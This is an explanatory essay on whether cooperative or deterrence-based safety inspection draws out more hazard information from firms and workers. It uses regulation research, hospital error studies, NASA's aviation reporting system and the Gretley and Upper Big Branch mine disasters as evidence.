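# Cooperative and adversarial relations between inspectors and firms, and what each does to the flow of safety information

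## How safety information reaches an inspector

A safety inspector checks, on behalf of a public regulator, whether a firm follows the safety rules that apply to it. Governments send inspectors into mines, factories, aircraft hangars, nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms. Some regulators rely on advice, persuasion and time to correct faults, and hold penalties back. Writers on regulation call this cooperative enforcement. Others rely on detecting violations and penalising them predictably, which is called deterrence-based enforcement. Part of the long argument over which approach makes workplaces safer is about which one leads people to tell the inspector more about what is dangerous.

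Inspectors see little of a firm's work themselves, so they depend on others to tell them about hazards. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, review research on US air and water pollution rules and describe inspections as infrequent and penalties as rare. Between inspections, only the people who work at a firm can see its hazards. Auditors, who check a firm against stated requirements, have the same problem, as do evaluators, who test AI systems or the safety practices of the companies that develop them.

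### What the firm knows, and why it keeps quiet

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) treats gathering information from firms as a strategic game. The paper is mostly about how regulators write rules, but much of its reasoning also applies to inspection. Firms own the production process, run their own tests and hear complaints from customers and workers. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about the health risks of vinyl chloride emissions, decades before government did. Trying to reproduce such knowledge from outside is slow and often fails. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to show that manufacturers added nicotine to cigarettes, its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. The agency made much more progress once it found industry insiders who would talk.

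Firms have good reasons to withhold information from regulators. A regulator can use what it learns to justify stricter requirements later, a firm can't take back a disclosure, and staying silent does it almost no harm. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that both know something awkward about their industry. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If both reveal, each gets 6. If only one reveals, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets 0. Once both are silent, neither has a reason to speak, because a firm that revealed alone would drop from 10 to 8.

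Now suppose firm B would get 11 from revealing alone, perhaps because the resulting rule would cost its rival more than it cost B. Whatever firm A does, B then does better by revealing. It gets 11 instead of 10 if A stays silent, and 6 instead of 0 if A reveals. Firm A can predict this, so it reveals too and gets 4 instead of 0. A regulator can use this by looking for the firm with the least to lose from revealing, or by rewarding any firm that reveals.

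Rival firms are a weaker source of information in an inspection. Competitors may know that a solvent is toxic, but only people inside the plant can report that one of its valves has been sticking since March.

Regulators can often order a firm to answer questions, but they have to know what to ask for, and they can rarely tell whether an answer is complete. Coglianese and colleagues cite Stephen Breyer, the US judge and scholar of regulation, for the observation that adversarial questioning draws narrower answers, which help less when the agency moves on to its next set of questions. They also describe an amnesty at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). US law required companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the agency waived penalties for five years, companies produced 11,000 old studies that they had never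 disclosed. The case can be used to support either a cooperative or an adversarial approach, because the threat of fines had failed to bring the studies out, but the agency could offer a waiver only because that threat existed.

### Three channels, and who pays for using them

Inspectors get safety information from their own observations, reports from management and what workers tell them. These sources differ most in who bears the consequences of speaking.

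When inspectors observe a site directly, nobody in the firm has to take the personal risk of speaking up. But visits take staff time, and each one shows the inspector only a single day, which may be unusual. Carrigan and Harrington point out that firms which know when to expect an inspection have an incentive to comply only then. For example, Ulla Forseth's chapter in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* (2024), edited by Le Coze and Journé, cites a safety representative in Norway's offshore oil industry (a worker with a formal safety role under Norwegian law) who described window dressing before the regulator came. Critics of strict rule-by-rule enforcement, whom Carrigan and Harrington summarise, also say that it draws inspectors towards the rules that are easiest to check, which may have little to do with the worst hazards.

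Management's reports cover the days when no inspector is there. They include accident notifications, legally required monitoring data, accounts of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and voluntary disclosures, in which a firm tells the regulator about a violation or hazard that the regulator has not found. The firm that reports may itself face a fine, an order to stop work or closer scrutiny. It also chooses what goes into the report. Coglianese and colleagues cite Eli Lilly, which left overseas deaths out of its application to market the drug Oraflex. The drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it.

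Legislators can also penalise firms for failing to report. In the US Coast Guard's oil-spill programme, as Carrigan and Harrington describe it, the statutory penalty for a spill was $5,000, while failing to disclose one could bring a $10,000 penalty, a year in jail or both. Inspections can encourage reporting too. Carrigan and Harrington describe a 1990 study by Magat and Viscusi of American pulp and paper mills, which had to measure their discharges and report them every month. Inspectors mainly checked whether the mills were reporting honestly, and inspections led mills to report more often.

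Workers know things that never reach management's reports, sometimes because management doesn't know them. A maintenance technician, for example, knows which alarm the night shift switches off. But telling an outsider puts the worker at personal risk. Coglianese and colleagues judge the risk of retribution to be clearest for employees who disclose information that damages their employer. In their account, these employees lose their jobs and can expect trouble finding work in the same industry. Most of the benefit of disclosure goes to other people. A company can absorb a fine much more easily than a technician can absorb a dismissal, so the technician may fear an inspector whom the company considers harmless.

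Regulators and legislators can reduce what people risk by raising safety concerns. Coglianese and colleagues found that once the tobacco investigators had promised confidentiality, an appeal to civic duty was enough to persuade most informants to talk. Norwegian law goes further and gives safety representatives the right to halt work that puts life or health in immediate danger, without any financial consequence for themselves.

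### Tone, penalties, help and distance

"Cooperative" and "adversarial" each cover at least four things that an inspector can vary separately: tone, readiness to penalise, technical help and distance. Tone is whether the inspector is courteous and listens, or treats everyone as a suspect. Technical help is whether the inspector explains how to fix a fault or only records it. Distance is how well the inspector knows the firm's managers, how long they have dealt with each other and how much either depends on the other's goodwill.

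An inspector can be both courteous and strict, and research on enforcement has partly recognised this. Carrigan and Harrington describe a scheme, proposed by May and Winter in 2000, that separates formalism (how rigid and rule-bound the inspector's dealings with the firm are) from coercion (how willing the inspector is to threaten). Under this scheme, an inspector could chat informally with a firm's staff and still issue a penalty notice. The scheme does not cover how much the inspector helps the firm or how much distance the inspector keeps from it.

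Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, the offshore regulator at the time of Forseth's research, combined a friendly tone with heavy penalties and a refusal to propose specific solutions. It described itself as both "guide dog" and "watch dog". It preferred dialogue and kept orders, fines and shutdowns in reserve. In 2017 it halted production on Goliat, a large platform in the Barents Sea, because electrical problems had created a risk of a major accident. It didn't propose solutions because it thought advice would take responsibility away from the company. Small companies told researchers that they wanted more specific advice. Some managers wanted conversations in which they could discuss a problem openly without it coming up again at a future audit, a concern about penalties that a friendly tone does not resolve.

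The elements probably also affect people differently. A manager deciding whether to disclose a violation will care mainly about what happens next, so the inspector's readiness to penalise should matter most. A worker may care more about the inspector's distance from management. An inspector who is on first-name terms with the plant manager seems approachable to the manager, but workers may be reluctant to confide in the inspector. If so, the same closeness could lead managers to disclose more and workers to disclose less, and a study that measured only one group's disclosures would be misleading about the effect of cooperation.

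### Why report counts mislead

It would be convenient to settle all this by counting reports. If cooperative inspectors receive more of them, people must be telling cooperative inspectors more. The trouble is that a count is a product of two numbers:

reports = hazards × share of hazards reported

A safer plant can file more hazard reports than a more dangerous one. If plant A has 100 hazards and reports 20% of them, it files 20 reports and leaves 80 hazards unknown to the inspector. If plant B has 60 hazards and reports 60% of them, it files 36 reports and leaves only 24 unknown. Plant B is safer, but it looks nearly twice as bad if the inspector only counts reports. Changes in one plant's count can mislead in the same way. If plant A's workers lost their fear and began to report 60% of hazards, its reports would triple from 20 to 60 with no new hazards.

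Psych Safety's summary *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes a study of medication errors that Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson published in 1996. She compared eight units in two teaching hospitals and expected the better-led ones to have fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators reviewed patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, with higher rates in units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly. Detected errors and ratings of the manager's coaching had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated.

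Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report errors. The most persuasive evidence is in a note to the paper, where she split the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with coaching. For errors that chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. If the well-led units had simply made more mistakes, the charts should have shown that too. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse from one of the punitive units recalls, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

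Edmondson's sample of eight units was very small. A direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with detected errors, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson conceded that her data could not separate errors made from errors detected. The study also applies to inspectors only by analogy, because the person the nurses feared or trusted was their own manager rather than an outside inspector who could fine the hospital.

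In a later hospital study, *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units and counted the medication errors that each unit filed in its hospital's reporting system over the next six months. Units whose nurses more often discussed errors and questioned routines filed fewer reports, most clearly where the nurses also trusted their manager. Vogus and Sutcliffe say that most studies agree with them. They also reasonably argue that if many reports were the mark of a healthy unit, other signs of safety should improve as reports rise. The signs they looked at worsened instead; for instance, nurse managers gave lower safety ratings to units with many reports.

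So a low count can mean real safety. But in the same regressions, among units with similar safety practices, those with more trust in the manager filed more reports, which fits Edmondson better. Good practice may well reduce the number of errors while trust raises the share that people report. Vogus and Sutcliffe also warn that reporting systems in earlier studies captured only 5% to 15% of medication errors. At those rates, one ward with 100 errors could file 5 reports and another with 100 errors could file 15.

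From 1999 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used counts like these to send inspectors to the sites with the highest injury and illness rates, which employers reported in an annual survey. Carrigan and Harrington cite research showing that this method misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately or because their violations have not hurt anyone yet. A regulator using it to choose between the two plants above would inspect plant B.

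An inspector can estimate how many hazards go unreported by using a second measure that doesn't depend on the same people's willingness to report. Suppose a plant has filed 20 hazard reports, and an inspector walking through it finds ten hazards, two of which the plant had already reported. That suggests the plant reports about 20% of its hazards, so it has about 100 in total. This estimate is rough and probably too low, since the hazards that are easy for an inspector to spot are likely to be the ones that staff report as well. Another check is to ask staff directly, in an anonymous survey, whether they keep quiet about hazards.

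### Where the positions part

There are three competing positions on how inspectors should behave. The first is that inspectors should act as allies, because people tell more to someone who helps them and holds back penalties. The second is that inspectors should keep their distance and penalise predictably, because firms disclose information when they expect to be penalised for hiding it, and friendly inspectors become lenient. The third, responsive regulation, is that inspectors should start with persuasion and move to heavier sanctions if the firm does not cooperate.

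Supporters of cooperative and adversarial inspection disagree about facts as much as about values. They dispute whether the prospect of a penalty leads firms to disclose hazards or hide them, whether a close relationship makes an inspector better informed, more lenient, or both, and whether workers feel they can talk to an inspector who gets on well with management. Responsive regulation faces a further difficulty, because a firm may stop confiding in an adviser who could later use what it said to punish it.

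## The case for inspectors as allies

### Why resentful managers go quiet

People who want inspectors to act as allies assume that plant managers usually try to run a safe site. The best-known statement of this position is Bardach and Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982, reissued in 2002), which criticized what they called regulatory unreasonableness. A rule that makes sense for most factories can be pointless in a particular one, and an inspector who enforces it there burdens the firm without protecting anyone.

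Suppose an inspector fines a foundry because a guardrail is two inches too low on a platform that nobody uses. The manager pays and concludes that the inspector doesn't care whether the place is safe. At the next visit, the manager answers only what he is asked and doesn't mention that a crane's brake has begun to slip, which the inspector would never have noticed. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, cite Bardach and Kagan's warning that some firms may go further, developing a "culture of regulatory resistance" and putting more effort into fighting the regulator than into safety.

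Keith Hawkins found inspectors who already worked much as Bardach and Kagan recommended. For *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), he followed the field officers of English water authorities, who policed what factories and farms discharged into rivers. The officers negotiated compliance over months and saved prosecution mostly for polluters they thought blameworthy. They dealt with the same firms for years, and a works manager on good terms with an officer might call when a tank leaked. Hawkins and Bridget Hutter later argued, in a passage that Gunningham and Sinclair quote, that many firms obey the law because they think it is right to do so or accept the law as legitimate. Penalties that look unfair could weaken both motives.

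Steven Kelman's *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981) compared workplace inspection in the two countries. The rules were about equally strict, but American inspectors had to cite the violations they saw, and serious ones brought a fine on the first visit. Swedish inspectors mostly told employers what to fix and seldom sought a penalty. Kelman concluded that the gentler approach did not lead to worse compliance. But Swedish workplaces also had union safety stewards who could halt dangerous work, so Swedish inspectors had less need to be strict.

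Neither book measures how much firms told inspectors. Hawkins recorded what officers did and why they believed in it, and the two countries Kelman compared differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the inspectors' manner. The Australian state of New South Wales offers a closer comparison, because its mines inspectorate moved from one approach to the other within a few years.

### The flooding at Gretley

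At about 5.30 on the morning of 14 November 1996, four men were cutting a new roadway in the Gretley coal mine when their machine broke into the Young Wallsend Colliery, an abandoned mine full of water. The water drowned all four men and threw the machine, which weighed at least 35 tonnes, more than 17 metres back down the tunnel. Gretley's approved plan showed the old workings more than 100 metres away, but they were 7 or 8 metres away when the night shift began.

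In *Report of a formal investigation under Section 98*, Judge James Staunton, who led the official inquiry, traced the mistake to the Department of Mineral Resources, which also employed the mine inspectors. The department held an old plan of Young Wallsend with some workings in red, others in black, and no key. Someone there took the colours to mean two coal seams at different depths and drew a separate sheet for each, but the colours came from two surveys of a single seam. The sheet for the seam that Gretley was mining therefore left out the red workings, which reached over 100 metres further. A file in the state archives explained the colours, but nobody had looked at it. Staunton blamed the department for carelessness. He also blamed the mine's surveyor and two successive managers, who had relied on the sheets without checking where they came from.

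Men underground had seen warning signs. On 4 November a deputy (a supervisor with legal safety duties) reported a build-up of water, and an undermanager suggested drilling ahead to test the ground. The undermanager in charge was unconvinced, and the mine's manager never heard about it. On the afternoon of 13 November another deputy reported a "considerable amount of water seepage" at the coal face. The undermanager who received this report measured the distance to the old mine on the faulty plan but did nothing more, and nobody told the undermanager running the night shift about the seepage.

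All this happened under a cooperative inspectorate. In the seven years before the flood, 33 people died in the state's coal mines, and Gunningham and Sinclair found that none of the deaths led to a prosecution. Gunningham had studied the inspectorate in the 1980s and found that inspectors routinely warned managers at the Baryulgil asbestos mine before visiting, which gave the managers time to clean up. The inspectorate had other powers, and the NSW Government, in *Government's Response to the Report on the Gretley Coal Mine Public Inquiry* (1998), counted more than 50 orders to stop production over five years. But when Gretley applied to mine the area, the district inspector's report did not mention Young Wallsend. The chief inspector noticed that the application contained no risk assessment. He favoured self-regulation and chose not to demand one, a decision that Staunton criticised.

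Gretley suggests that friendly relations with inspectors are not enough. Staunton did not find that anyone had hidden the seepage for fear of an inspector. The warning did not get from one shift to the next, and managers could not have passed on a danger they had not recognised. Trust inside a mine matters as well as trust in the inspectorate. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *A Cluster of Mistrust*, cite an investigation which found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting at Tasmania's Beaconsfield gold mine before the collapse there.

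### After the prosecutions

The government responded to the inquiry by promising more prosecutions. A new investigations unit, staffed mainly by former police officers, took over serious cases. In 2004 another judge, Patricia Staunton, found two companies, two mine managers and a surveyor guilty of safety offences over Gretley. International Coal News, in *Gretley penalties handed down*, reported that each company was fined A$400,000 for failures in planning, research and assessment. According to the Mining and Energy Union's *Remembering Gretley* (2024), these were the first convictions over a death in the 200-year history of the state's coal industry.

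An appeal court cleared the surveyor in 2006. Sources disagree about the earlier of the two managers. Gunningham and Sinclair write that the court upheld his conviction, while Seymour (2009), in a conference presentation, lists him as not guilty because he was too far removed from events.

By August 2008 the department had won 33 prosecutions under the enforcement policy it introduced in 1999. Gunningham and Sinclair studied how this had affected relations between the mines and the inspectors, who visited most sizeable mines about every six weeks. They held 151 interviews at 13 mine sites, split about equally between managers and employees, and talked to twelve people in corporate management, ten inspectors and eight union officials. Most conversations were private and confidential and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

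Managers and inspectors agreed that the mines now told inspectors less. Inspectors remembered mines answering questions openly and handing over documents without being asked. Now managers were guarded, and one inspector estimated that they refused to talk without a lawyer present 10 to 20 per cent of the time. A corporate executive admitted that his company was reluctant to disclose fully. Companies also brought lawyers into their own accident investigations from the start, which had been very unusual before Gretley. Involving lawyers this early could keep the causes of an accident from the mine's own staff as well as from the inspector.

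Many inspectors also stopped giving advice because a company might later use it as a defence in court. One manager complained that inspectors now took a "hands-off approach". This deprived the mines of technical help and the inspectors of informal conversations in which a manager might mention a problem.

A minority of inspectors still kept the mines' trust. One described himself as "80 per cent advisor and 20 per cent policeman". These inspectors usually issued only an advice notice when a mine was open about a fault, and used their powers when it would not act. Engineering inspectors also ran meetings, usually quarterly, for their counterparts from every mine in a district. They took no minutes, so that people could raise problems without fear of prosecution, and reported attendance of 95 to 100 per cent. All these inspectors worked under the same law and for the same department as the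 others, which suggests that an inspector's own conduct still mattered a good deal.

### How much the interviews can prove

Gunningham and Sinclair say they had no credible statistics on whether the breakdown made mines less safe. There were too few deaths each year to show a trend, and the department had no computer database of incidents before Gretley. So nobody can compare what mines disclosed before and after the prosecutions. The finding rests on people's memories of a more open past, and they may remember it as more open than it was.

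Managers also had an interest in saying that prosecuting managers backfires. Mining companies were campaigning to weaken the safety laws at the time, and a coal industry research programme helped to pay for the study. Xstrata, which had taken on liability for Gretley when it bought into the mine, told a government review that lessons from fatal accidents took more than two years to emerge because everyone involved stayed "tight-lipped" during a prosecution.

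The inspectors' accounts are more persuasive because inspectors had less to gain from the companies' campaign, though many had liked their old role as advisers. Those quoted on withheld information are inspectors, managers and executives, so the study doesn't show whether miners told inspectors more or less once the inspectorate got tough. Some interviewees may never have dealt with this inspectorate. *ACARP*, Price's trade-press article on an industry report by Gunningham and Sinclair that seems to draw on the same research, describes around 150 interviews across New South Wales and neighbouring Queensland.

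Penalties were also only part of the problem. Companies accused the department of breaking informal promises about which equipment it would allow. Some inspectors had put managers' private remarks into official letters, which would make anyone more careful about what they said. Managers were angriest about the prosecution of individuals who, in their view, had done nothing blameworthy. The interviews are good evidence that this kind of prosecution makes managers talk less, but they provide little evidence about the effect of fining a company that knowingly ignores a hazard.

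### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

American aviation took a different approach and set up a separate channel for reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but it had no way to pass the warning to other airlines. In April 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, and NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, launched the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

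The FAA pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports. The FAA had briefly tried to collect them itself, and found that people were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has aviation expertise and no power to discipline anyone. A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else involved in flying describes what happened on a form, online or on paper.
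2. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA detaches the strip that carries the reporter's name and contact details, stamps it with the date and posts it back as proof of filing. It also removes other identifying details from the account.
4. The analysts add the account to a public database, and alert the FAA or others if it describes an urgent hazard.

A report is confidential when it arrives, meaning that NASA knows who wrote it but promises not to reveal the name. It becomes anonymous once NASA has finished processing it.

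The reporter also gets limited immunity. According to *These are the times for all good pilots*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, if someone breaks a rule inadvertently, commits no crime and reports within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but imposes no penalty. The scheme excludes accidents, cases that raise doubts about a person's competence, and people whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, on the flight-training site CFI Notebook, notes that the FAA also undertakes not to use the reports themselves, so it has to learn of a violation some other way, for instance from radar.

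Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake. She thinks the FAA has a 5% chance of noticing, and would suspend her licence for 60 days if it did. If she keeps quiet, her expected loss is 3 days of flying. If she confessed to the FAA without immunity, she would lose all 60. If she reports to NASA in time, she loses none, even if the FAA finds out. Economists' models of self-reporting analyse the same kind of choice. As with the EPA's amnesty, the offer is attractive only because she would otherwise risk a penalty.

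The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days, by NASA's count. General Aviation News (2025) puts the total at more than 100,000 a year, or over 8,000 a month. Some of that growth must come from heavier air traffic and easier online filing, and some pilots file mainly to protect themselves. The total shows that a very large number of people will describe their own mistakes to a government agency on these terms, though it doesn't measure what share of errors goes unreported. NASA sends the lessons back through a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK* (2026), which it says is read over 1.5 million times a year. NASA has also served as the independent recipient of reports for American railways.

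None of this depends on a friendly inspector. Most reporters never meet anyone from NASA, and NASA doesn't help them fix what went wrong. They are protected from a penalty, and they report to an agency that has no power over them. The drawback is that the FAA learns that crews keep misreading a certain procedure without learning which crews, so it can correct the procedure but can't go after an airline that trains its pilots badly.

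In 2015 the FAA brought some of this thinking into its own inspectors' work, where they do know who made the mistake. Under its Compliance Philosophy, an inspector who finds a violation first asks why it happened. If the cause was a simple mistake, a flawed procedure, a misunderstanding or lapsed skills, the usual remedy is training, counselling or a better procedure. The FAA keeps enforcement for people who break rules deliberately or recklessly, or who won't correct the problem. Inspectors have to judge whether an explanation is honest, and a firm can exploit that, as Southwest Airlines had already done with an earlier voluntary disclosure scheme.

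### Confidential ratings in the nuclear industry

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran America's nuclear reactors founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The accident also led researchers to study how far an industry can regulate itself, as Le Coze and Journé recount. One of them, Joseph Rees, wrote the best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The companies were hostages in the sense that a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public and politicians against all of them, so each had a stake in how well its rivals ran their reactors.

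INPO sends a team into each plant every couple of years. Some team members are on loan from other nuclear companies, so they know the job and can suggest what has worked elsewhere. They watch operators, interview staff and discuss their findings with the plant's managers. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It publishes neither the rating nor the report, so a manager can show the team a weakness without it ending up in the press.

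An INPO team may be helpful and discreet, but the ratings still have consequences. INPO presents them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a bad rating humiliates the head of a company in front of people whose businesses depend on his plant and whose opinion he probably values most. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management privately for years and saw little change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives left the following year. INPO's pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted. The industry's safety record improved after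 1979, but the Commission tightened its own rules over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### Honest mistakes and credible penalties

The case for inspectors as allies is strongest for honest mistakes. A penalty can make people a little more careful, but it can't do much to deter an unintended slip, and it gives whoever made the slip a good reason to hide it. Often nobody else knows about the slip, so the inspector may lose the only warning there was going to be. This loss matters most where the same people deal with each other for years, as in mining, and where learning about one firm's near miss could prevent another's disaster, as in aviation.

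The argument is much weaker for a firm that cuts corners on purpose, because the firm gains from doing so and kind treatment gives it no reason to admit it. The aviation and nuclear schemes both allow for this by keeping penalties available. The FAA can still suspend a pilot who breaks a rule deliberately, even if she has reported it to NASA, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant whose managers ignore INPO.

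## The case for distance and penalties

### What a violation costs

A firm that breaks safety rules to save money has little use for advice. Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, draw on a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker to explain how supporters of penalties think about such a firm. In their view, the firm complies only if a violation is likely to cost more than it saves. A regulator therefore has to make penalties heavy enough, and detection likely enough, that violations are unprofitable.

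Suppose a workshop would have to spend $8,000 a year to keep its paint room ventilation working. An inspector has a 2% chance of visiting in any year and would fine the workshop $50,000 if the ventilation wasn't working.

expected penalty = chance of inspection × fine = 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

An owner who cares only about money is $7,000 a year better off leaving the ventilation broken. To change his mind, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $400,000, raise the chance of a visit above 16%, or raise both by less. A friendlier inspector wouldn't do either, and even if she visited every year and gave excellent advice, the owner would still have to pay $8,000 to follow it and could ignore it without paying anything.

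The same calculation shows why firms hide faults. If the owner can conceal the fault in half of all inspections by posting a lookout at the gate, his expected penalty falls by half, to $500 a year, so the lookout is worth $500 a year to him. With a fine of $400,000, the lookout would be worth $4,000, so heavier fines make both concealment and compliance more attractive. Supporters of penalties can respond by proposing surprise visits and a separate, heavier penalty for hiding a violation, as in the Coast Guard's oil-spill programme.

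Earnhart and Glicksman note that firms can face lawsuits, legal fees and damage to their reputation as well as fines. Carrigan and Harrington distinguish specific deterrence, which stops the punished firm from offending again, from general deterrence, which warns other firms. If inspectors visit only 2% of workshops a year, most of a penalty's effect has to come from general deterrence. A regulator can also concentrate its visits on known offenders. If the workshop could expect an inspection every year after its first fine, leaving the ventilation broken would cost it $50,000 a year.

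Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators* quotes a review of British regulation that found penalties often did not reflect what a business had gained by breaking the law. This lets illegal operators undercut honest ones. The review also predicted that higher penalties would reduce the number of inspections needed.

Some comparisons support the argument. Earnhart and Glicksman cite a 1995 study by Harrison, who found that pulp and paper mills complied with water pollution rules significantly less often in Canada, where regulators mostly cooperated, than in the United States. In the same year, Burby found that the American states with the best programmes against soil erosion tended to be highly coercive. Kelman's comparison of America and Sweden pointed the other way, but all three studies compare places that differ in more than their inspectors. Harrison's and Burby's studies also measure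 compliance rather than how much anyone told the regulator.

### Pearce and Tombs against Hawkins

Calculations like the workshop owner's matter only if real firms make them. In *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, Pearce and Tombs (1990) attacked the "compliance school", researchers who thought that most firms do not. The school included Keith Hawkins, whose study of English water officers had described patient negotiation sympathetically. In Pearce and Tombs's summary, the school saw companies as "political citizens" rather than "amoral calculators". On this view, companies sometimes err, but usually through incompetence, so they need a consultant more than a policeman, and the law should treat their offences differently from other crimes.

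Pearce and Tombs were not persuaded that companies break safety rules through incompetence, or that incompetent companies therefore need advice rather than penalties. The second claim is certainly weak. A company may be incompetent because training and maintenance cost money, and a fine would then give it a reason to improve.

Hawkins (1990), in *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally*, replied that inspectors find vast numbers of violations, many of them minor, and have few resources, so they have to choose which to punish, and some persuasion is inevitable. He also argued that no single strategy makes every company comply. An Aunt Sally is a fairground target, and Hawkins uses the term to accuse his critics of attacking a straw man. He continued the argument in *Enforcing regulation. More of the Same from Pearce and Tombs* (1991). Black (2001), in *Managing Discretion*,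 takes another reason for patience from Hawkins's earlier work: new equipment and trained staff take time and money, so a firm often can't comply on the day an inspector asks.

Scarce resources justify overlooking a missing label, but they don't adequately explain the lack of prosecutions over deaths in the New South Wales coal mines before the Gretley flood. Hawkins also has to claim that lenient inspectors choose well because they understand the firms they deal with. An officer who has known a works manager for ten years may be right that the manager will fix a leak by Friday, but he may also have come to accept the manager's idea of what the firm can afford. He would probably explain his leniency in the same words either way, so a researcher observing him can't easily tell the difference. A better test would be to send a second inspector, who doesn't know the firm, to the same site unannounced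 and compare what the two find.

Agencies can also be lenient without having been captured by firms. Black describes a 1987 study in which Braithwaite and others concluded that most of the 101 Australian regulatory agencies they examined carried out perfunctory inspections by the rulebook and occasionally imposed a small penalty. These agencies mattered too little to be worth capturing.

The two sides also disagreed about how common corporate offending is. Tombs and Whyte (2010), in *A deadly consensus*, argued that cooperative theories assume most firms obey the law voluntarily and became influential because this was politically convenient. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe a review of 33 long-term studies from the United States, Australia and Europe. Offending was common in most of them, as Tombs and Whyte would expect, but a small number of firms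 accounted for a disproportionate share of the violations. The second finding is consistent with Hawkins's view that inspectors should punish selectively. However, the studies count only violations that regulators detected, and the counts don't show whether firms broke the law by calculation or by mistake.

Tombs and Whyte also worried about the effects of declining enforcement. Since 1974, British safety law has been based on the assumption that employers and workers share an interest in safety, and has relied on unions and inspectors to press employers who don't act on it. If both grow weak, that pressure disappears. Hazards' *A neutered watchdog* (2010), an article in a campaigning magazine, reports the further claim that Britain's Health and Safety Executive knew less and less about what was happening in workplaces as its investigations declined. This is plausible, since an investigation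 is one of a regulator's few chances to examine a workplace closely.

### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners and injured two. It was the largest American coal mine disaster in 40 years. A subsidiary of Massey Energy operated the mine.

The federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), interviewed 269 people and reviewed some 88,000 pages of documents. It concluded that a coal-cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays had probably ignited methane that had built up because of poor ventilation. The methane explosion was small, but it set off coal dust that the company had let accumulate throughout the mine. Enough powdered rock spread over the coal dust would have stopped the explosion from spreading.

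Inspectors had been active at the mine. According to MSHA, they spent more than 2,000 hours on regular inspections between January 2009 and the explosion, and also made 40 spot inspections. In the 2009 fiscal year they issued more orders there for "unwarrantable failure", which indicates greater negligence, than at any other coal mine in the country.

But the inspectors seldom saw the mine as it normally ran. When they arrived, a security guard alerted the dispatcher, who called the foremen underground. Crews hung ventilation curtains more tightly, and managers redirected air towards the section where the inspector was heading, which took air away from miners working elsewhere. If a crew couldn't correct a hazard in time, the foreman shut the section down, so the inspector never saw it in production. Federal law prohibits advance notice of inspections, but several dispatchers testified that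 upper management had told them to give it.

The paperwork was also misleading. Mines must record every hazard their examiners find in a book that inspectors and miners can read. At Upper Big Branch, managers kept separate production and maintenance books, and some hazards appeared only in those, including the practice of removing water sprays from the cutting machine. The agency's coal administrator explains in Safety+Health's *MSHA*, a trade-magazine report of a public briefing, that although mines may keep several books, leaving hazards out of the official one is illegal.

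Miners could have told the inspectors all this. Nobody had complained to MSHA since June 2006, although the agency ran a hotline that took anonymous complaints and the law protected miners who used it. One miner testified that his colleagues "know not to say anything because they know they'll probably get fired". Another said his boss had told him not to speak to inspectors. A foreman said that when people complained, the company moved them to the night shift or to a mine with little coal. A senior company official suspended another foreman for stopping production for an hour or two to patch ventilation leaks. Massey had its own safety hotline, but some miners were afraid to use that too.

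MSHA was investigating a disaster at a mine it had been inspecting, so it had an interest in blaming the company. Government Executive's *Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster* (2011) reported that the federal probe also brought criticism of MSHA. But MSHA's account isn't the only evidence of concealment. In October 2011 a jury convicted the mine's former security chief of lying to investigators about the warnings and of ordering a miner to dispose of documents. The Department of Labor, MSHA's parent department, counted three independent reports that supported its conclusions. *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), the report of an independent panel appointed by the state's governor, called the explosion a failure of basic safety practices.

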